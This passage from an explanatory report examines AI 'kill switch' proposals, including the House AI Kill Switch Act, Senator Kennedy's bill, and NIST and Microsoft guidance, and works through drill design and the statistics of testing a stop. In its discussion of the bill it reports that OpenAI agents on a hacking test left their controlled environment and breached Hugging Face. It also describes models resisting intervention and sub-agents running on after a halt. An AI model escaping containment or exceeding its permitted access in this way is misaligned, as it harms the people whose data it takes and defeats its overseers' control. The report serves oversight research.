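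The bill also does not require a test before an emergency. Homeland Security must verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review, but only after a company confirms it has carried out an order. The campaign site 5 Calls tells supporters in *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* that companies would have to "submit systems for mandatory testing before deployment", but the draft of 13 July contains no such requirement. Homeland Security might be able to add drills to its rules, or to the voluntary standards it would have to publish within 180 days.

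One clause could encourage or discourage testing. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that looks for faults and fixes them, but it might also protect one that never held a drill and first discovered the defect during an emergency.

### Would the bill have covered the July break-in?

Supporters use the July break-ins to argue for the bill. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) calls the break-ins "warning shots". But the bill probably would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

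The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. A lawyer could argue that the attack took place outside the test because the agents had left the controlled environment. The bill also covers technology that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI had never offered the main model to the public. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents, was publicly available.

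Even if the bill had applied, the Secretary would have needed to know which company to order to stop its model, and OpenAI did not discover its own part until nine days after the breach began. A legal power to stop a model can't shorten the time before discovery. The bill's required incident reports wouldn't either, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

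Moran has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Lieu's office. These reports could help other companies recognise a similar attack later, but seven days is too long to help stop one in progress.

### Who should control the switch

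Lieu argues that powerful AI systems can go rogue or "even resist human intervention", and that the government needs a way to intervene quickly. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* lists Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI among the bill's supporters. Moran, quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, calls it stewardship to ensure people can still control the technology they build. A government order would also overcome commercial pressure on companies not to use a kill switch.

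Republican senator John Kennedy would leave the decision with the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul said Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

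Thresholds like those in the House bill would exempt most medical software from needing its own kill switch, but they would not protect a doctor whose software relies on a model that the government shuts down. The House bill partly addresses this by directing Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require ways to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

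Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 and a California executive order among recent kill switch proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom issued the order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor's executive order normally directs state agencies, so a requirement with penalties for private companies would probably need a new law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that US senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move soon. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment".

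*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in the same month the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The objection quoted in the headline is that superintelligent systems built in the US would overpower the country anyway. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a national switch for models that run abroad. It matters little for agents run by British companies, which can block an agent's login to their databases wherever the model was built.

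Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it is justified. The House bill names the official who can give the order and defines the incidents that justify it. But it leaves the scope unclear, because a "proportionate" order could mean anything from suspending one account to withdrawing a model from everyone. Even a narrow order can lead to a full withdrawal, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A drill could show beforehand whether a company can carry out a narrow order.

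### Guidance that mentions time

Voluntary guidance comes closer to asking for measurements than these laws and bills do. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating a system that behaves contrary to its intended use. It also asks that safety metrics reflect response times for failures. NIST wrote the framework before today's agents were common and left each organisation to decide what response time is acceptable.

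Singapore's framework for agents, also voluntary, puts more weight on choosing which actions must wait for a person's approval. For a 20-second deletion, this is more useful than a target for stopping quickly. For a slower incident, the shop could use two measures from the Canadian guide, time to pause and time to fix.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* says an organisation should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. For example, it might block inputs known to cause trouble, switch on content filters or restrict access. Broader measures follow during the first 24 hours, and permanent fixes over days or weeks.

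This target's weakness is that the clock starts when someone declares an incident. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders could have met the 60-minute target by declaring an incident at 16:37, almost two hours after the agents had read 956 secrets. OpenAI's newer procedure starts the clock when its monitoring flags the activity, which makes a slow assessment visible.

Microsoft also recommends at least one tabletop exercise a year, in which staff talk through an imagined incident involving AI. This can expose confusion about who decides, but it doesn't test whether the agent's login stops working. Microsoft notes that one successful test can't verify a fix, because an AI system may behave differently the next time, and recommends a period of observation after each stage.

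| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Who may order a stop | Time limit for the stop | Test before an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system | None | Yes, under Article 9, with measures that the provider chooses |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission | None fixed in the article | No test of the stop |
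| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies above the cost and revenue thresholds | The Secretary of Homeland Security | None in hours | None in the draft |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Any organisation that adopts it | Staff whom the organisation chooses | None | Regular safety evaluation, including response times |
| Microsoft's guidance (voluntary) | Any organisation that adopts it | Staff whom the organisation chooses | One action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident | One tabletop exercise a year |

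### What a convincing drill would record

A useful drill starts without warning. Suppose the shop's manager sets up a copy of the customer database with invented people in it, then makes a test agent send their details to an outside address at ten past two in the morning. The operator and the database administrator don't know that it is a drill. The manager has already written down how much of the list the shop could accept losing, so nobody can pick a convenient limit afterwards. An invented record of the drill might look like this:

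| Time | What happened | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The agent starts sending data | – |
| 02:13 | Software registers unusual traffic | 3 |
| 02:31 | The operator wakes and opens the alert | 18 |
| 02:38 | The operator recognises a leak and declares an incident | 7 |
| 02:40 | The operator decides to halt the agent | 2 |
| 02:42 | The operator blocks the agent's login | 2 |
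| 03:25 | The administrator finds and stops the last sub-agent | 43 |

The shop would easily pass Microsoft's test because it took a containment action four minutes after declaring the incident. But the full response took 75 minutes. If the sub-agent kept sending out 50 customers' details a minute during that time, it would have sent out 3,750 customers' details. The manager can also see from the record that a louder alert and a complete list of sub-agents would save far more time than a faster stop button.

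The last line of the record depends on finding every copy, and a team can't count copies it doesn't know about. The organiser of a drill can estimate how many the team misses by hiding some harmless test copies. Suppose a large company hides ten, and its staff find eight of them along with 40 real copies that were missing from the company's list. If the real copies are as easy to find as the test ones, the staff found about 80% of those too, so there are about 50 real unlisted copies and about ten are still running. With only ten test copies the estimate is rough, but it is more informative than a report that staff stopped everything they found.

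Approval gates need a different test, because a working stop is useless if the operator approves the deletion. The shop can occasionally place a dangerous request among the real ones, as Anthropic did in the experiment where testers refused only 13.6%, and make sure the planted request never runs, whatever the operator clicks. Planting more requests gives a more precise estimate of how many the operator catches, but it also teaches the operator to expect them, so the catch rate may be higher than it would be for a real danger that appears once a year. The extra watchfulness is useful, but the shop should keep planting requests if it wants to rely on it.

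### How many drills are enough

Suppose each drill has the same probability *p* of failing, and one result does not affect another. The probability that all *n* drills succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *p*, the solution is close to:

p ≈ 3 / n

| Clean drills in a row | The failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one drill a week |
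|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | About five months |
| 60 | 5% | About 14 months |
| 300 | 1% | Almost six years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 58 years |

One failure in 60 drills raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 5% to nearly 8%, and the shop would need 93 drills with no more than one failure to bring it back to 5%.

Whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the shop will need the stop. If its agent causes a leak once every two years, even a 5% failure rate means about one failed stop every 40 years. Across 10,000 such shops using the same system, there would be 5,000 leaks and up to 250 failed stops a year. A company that supplies agents to thousands of customers therefore needs much stronger evidence than any single customer does.

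The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real incidents. Sixty clean drills on weekday afternoons are very weak evidence of how staff would handle an alert at night. If the shop held half of them at night, the bound for the night shift would be about 10%, because only 30 drills would count towards it. Repeating one scenario is similarly limited, since staff learn to handle that scenario and the shop learns little about how they would handle others.

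Software can test the technical part of a stop more often than people can hold drills. Every night, a script could start a dummy agent, revoke its login and check that it can no longer change a copy of the database. After 300 clean nights, this part probably fails no more than 1% of the time. If 60 drills are also clean, the human part probably fails no more than 5% of the time, and the two together should fail at most about 6% of the time. Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%, rather than the 95% for each part, because either limit could be wrong.

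These drills can't help with the 20-second deletion. For that case, the shop has to show that the approval gate holds the command, that the operator recognises a bad command, and that the backup can be restored.

### Certificates for agents and records of drills

A deployer can run all these tests and still have no accepted way to show customers the results. The autonomy certificates proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* are one possible model. An agent's developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. Feng and colleagues base the idea on safety cases, which are similar arguments that a system is safe. The body would run its own private tests, then issue a certificate or ask for changes. Developers would store the certificate with the agent's technical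 details, where other developers and agents could read it.

Outside checks and renewal after significant changes would also work for evidence that an agent can be stopped in time. Feng and colleagues would allow faster renewal for minor updates. This matters because a shop that holds one drill a week would probably change its model before it completed 60 drills. The shop could keep its evidence about how quickly staff answer alerts, but it would have to retest whether its monitor detects the new model's mistakes.

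However, the certificate is a poor fit because it certifies a level of autonomy, not how long anyone takes to stop the agent. A level 4 certificate would show that the shop's agent asks for approval before certain actions, but a customer still wouldn't know whether the shop's operator reads the requests. Feng and colleagues also leave open how to design the level 5 off-switch.

The certificate would also go to the developer, although much of the stopping time depends on the deployer. Two shops could buy the same certified agent, and one might have a night shift, a tested backup and separate logins while the other had none. Two documents would make more sense. The developer's certificate could cover how the agent behaves and whether its processes end on command. The deployer's record could list the number of drills and failures, the slowest response, the hours and scenarios tested, and any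 copies that staff missed.

Companies may not want outsiders to see such records. When two members of Congress asked OpenAI about July's breach, the company declined to hand over the logs, according to Constantin. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt nonpublic information that companies submit under it from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is justified, since a description of exactly how a monitor failed could help an attacker. A count of failed drills and a list of response times reveal much less, and an independent body could check them against the full logs without publishing the logs.
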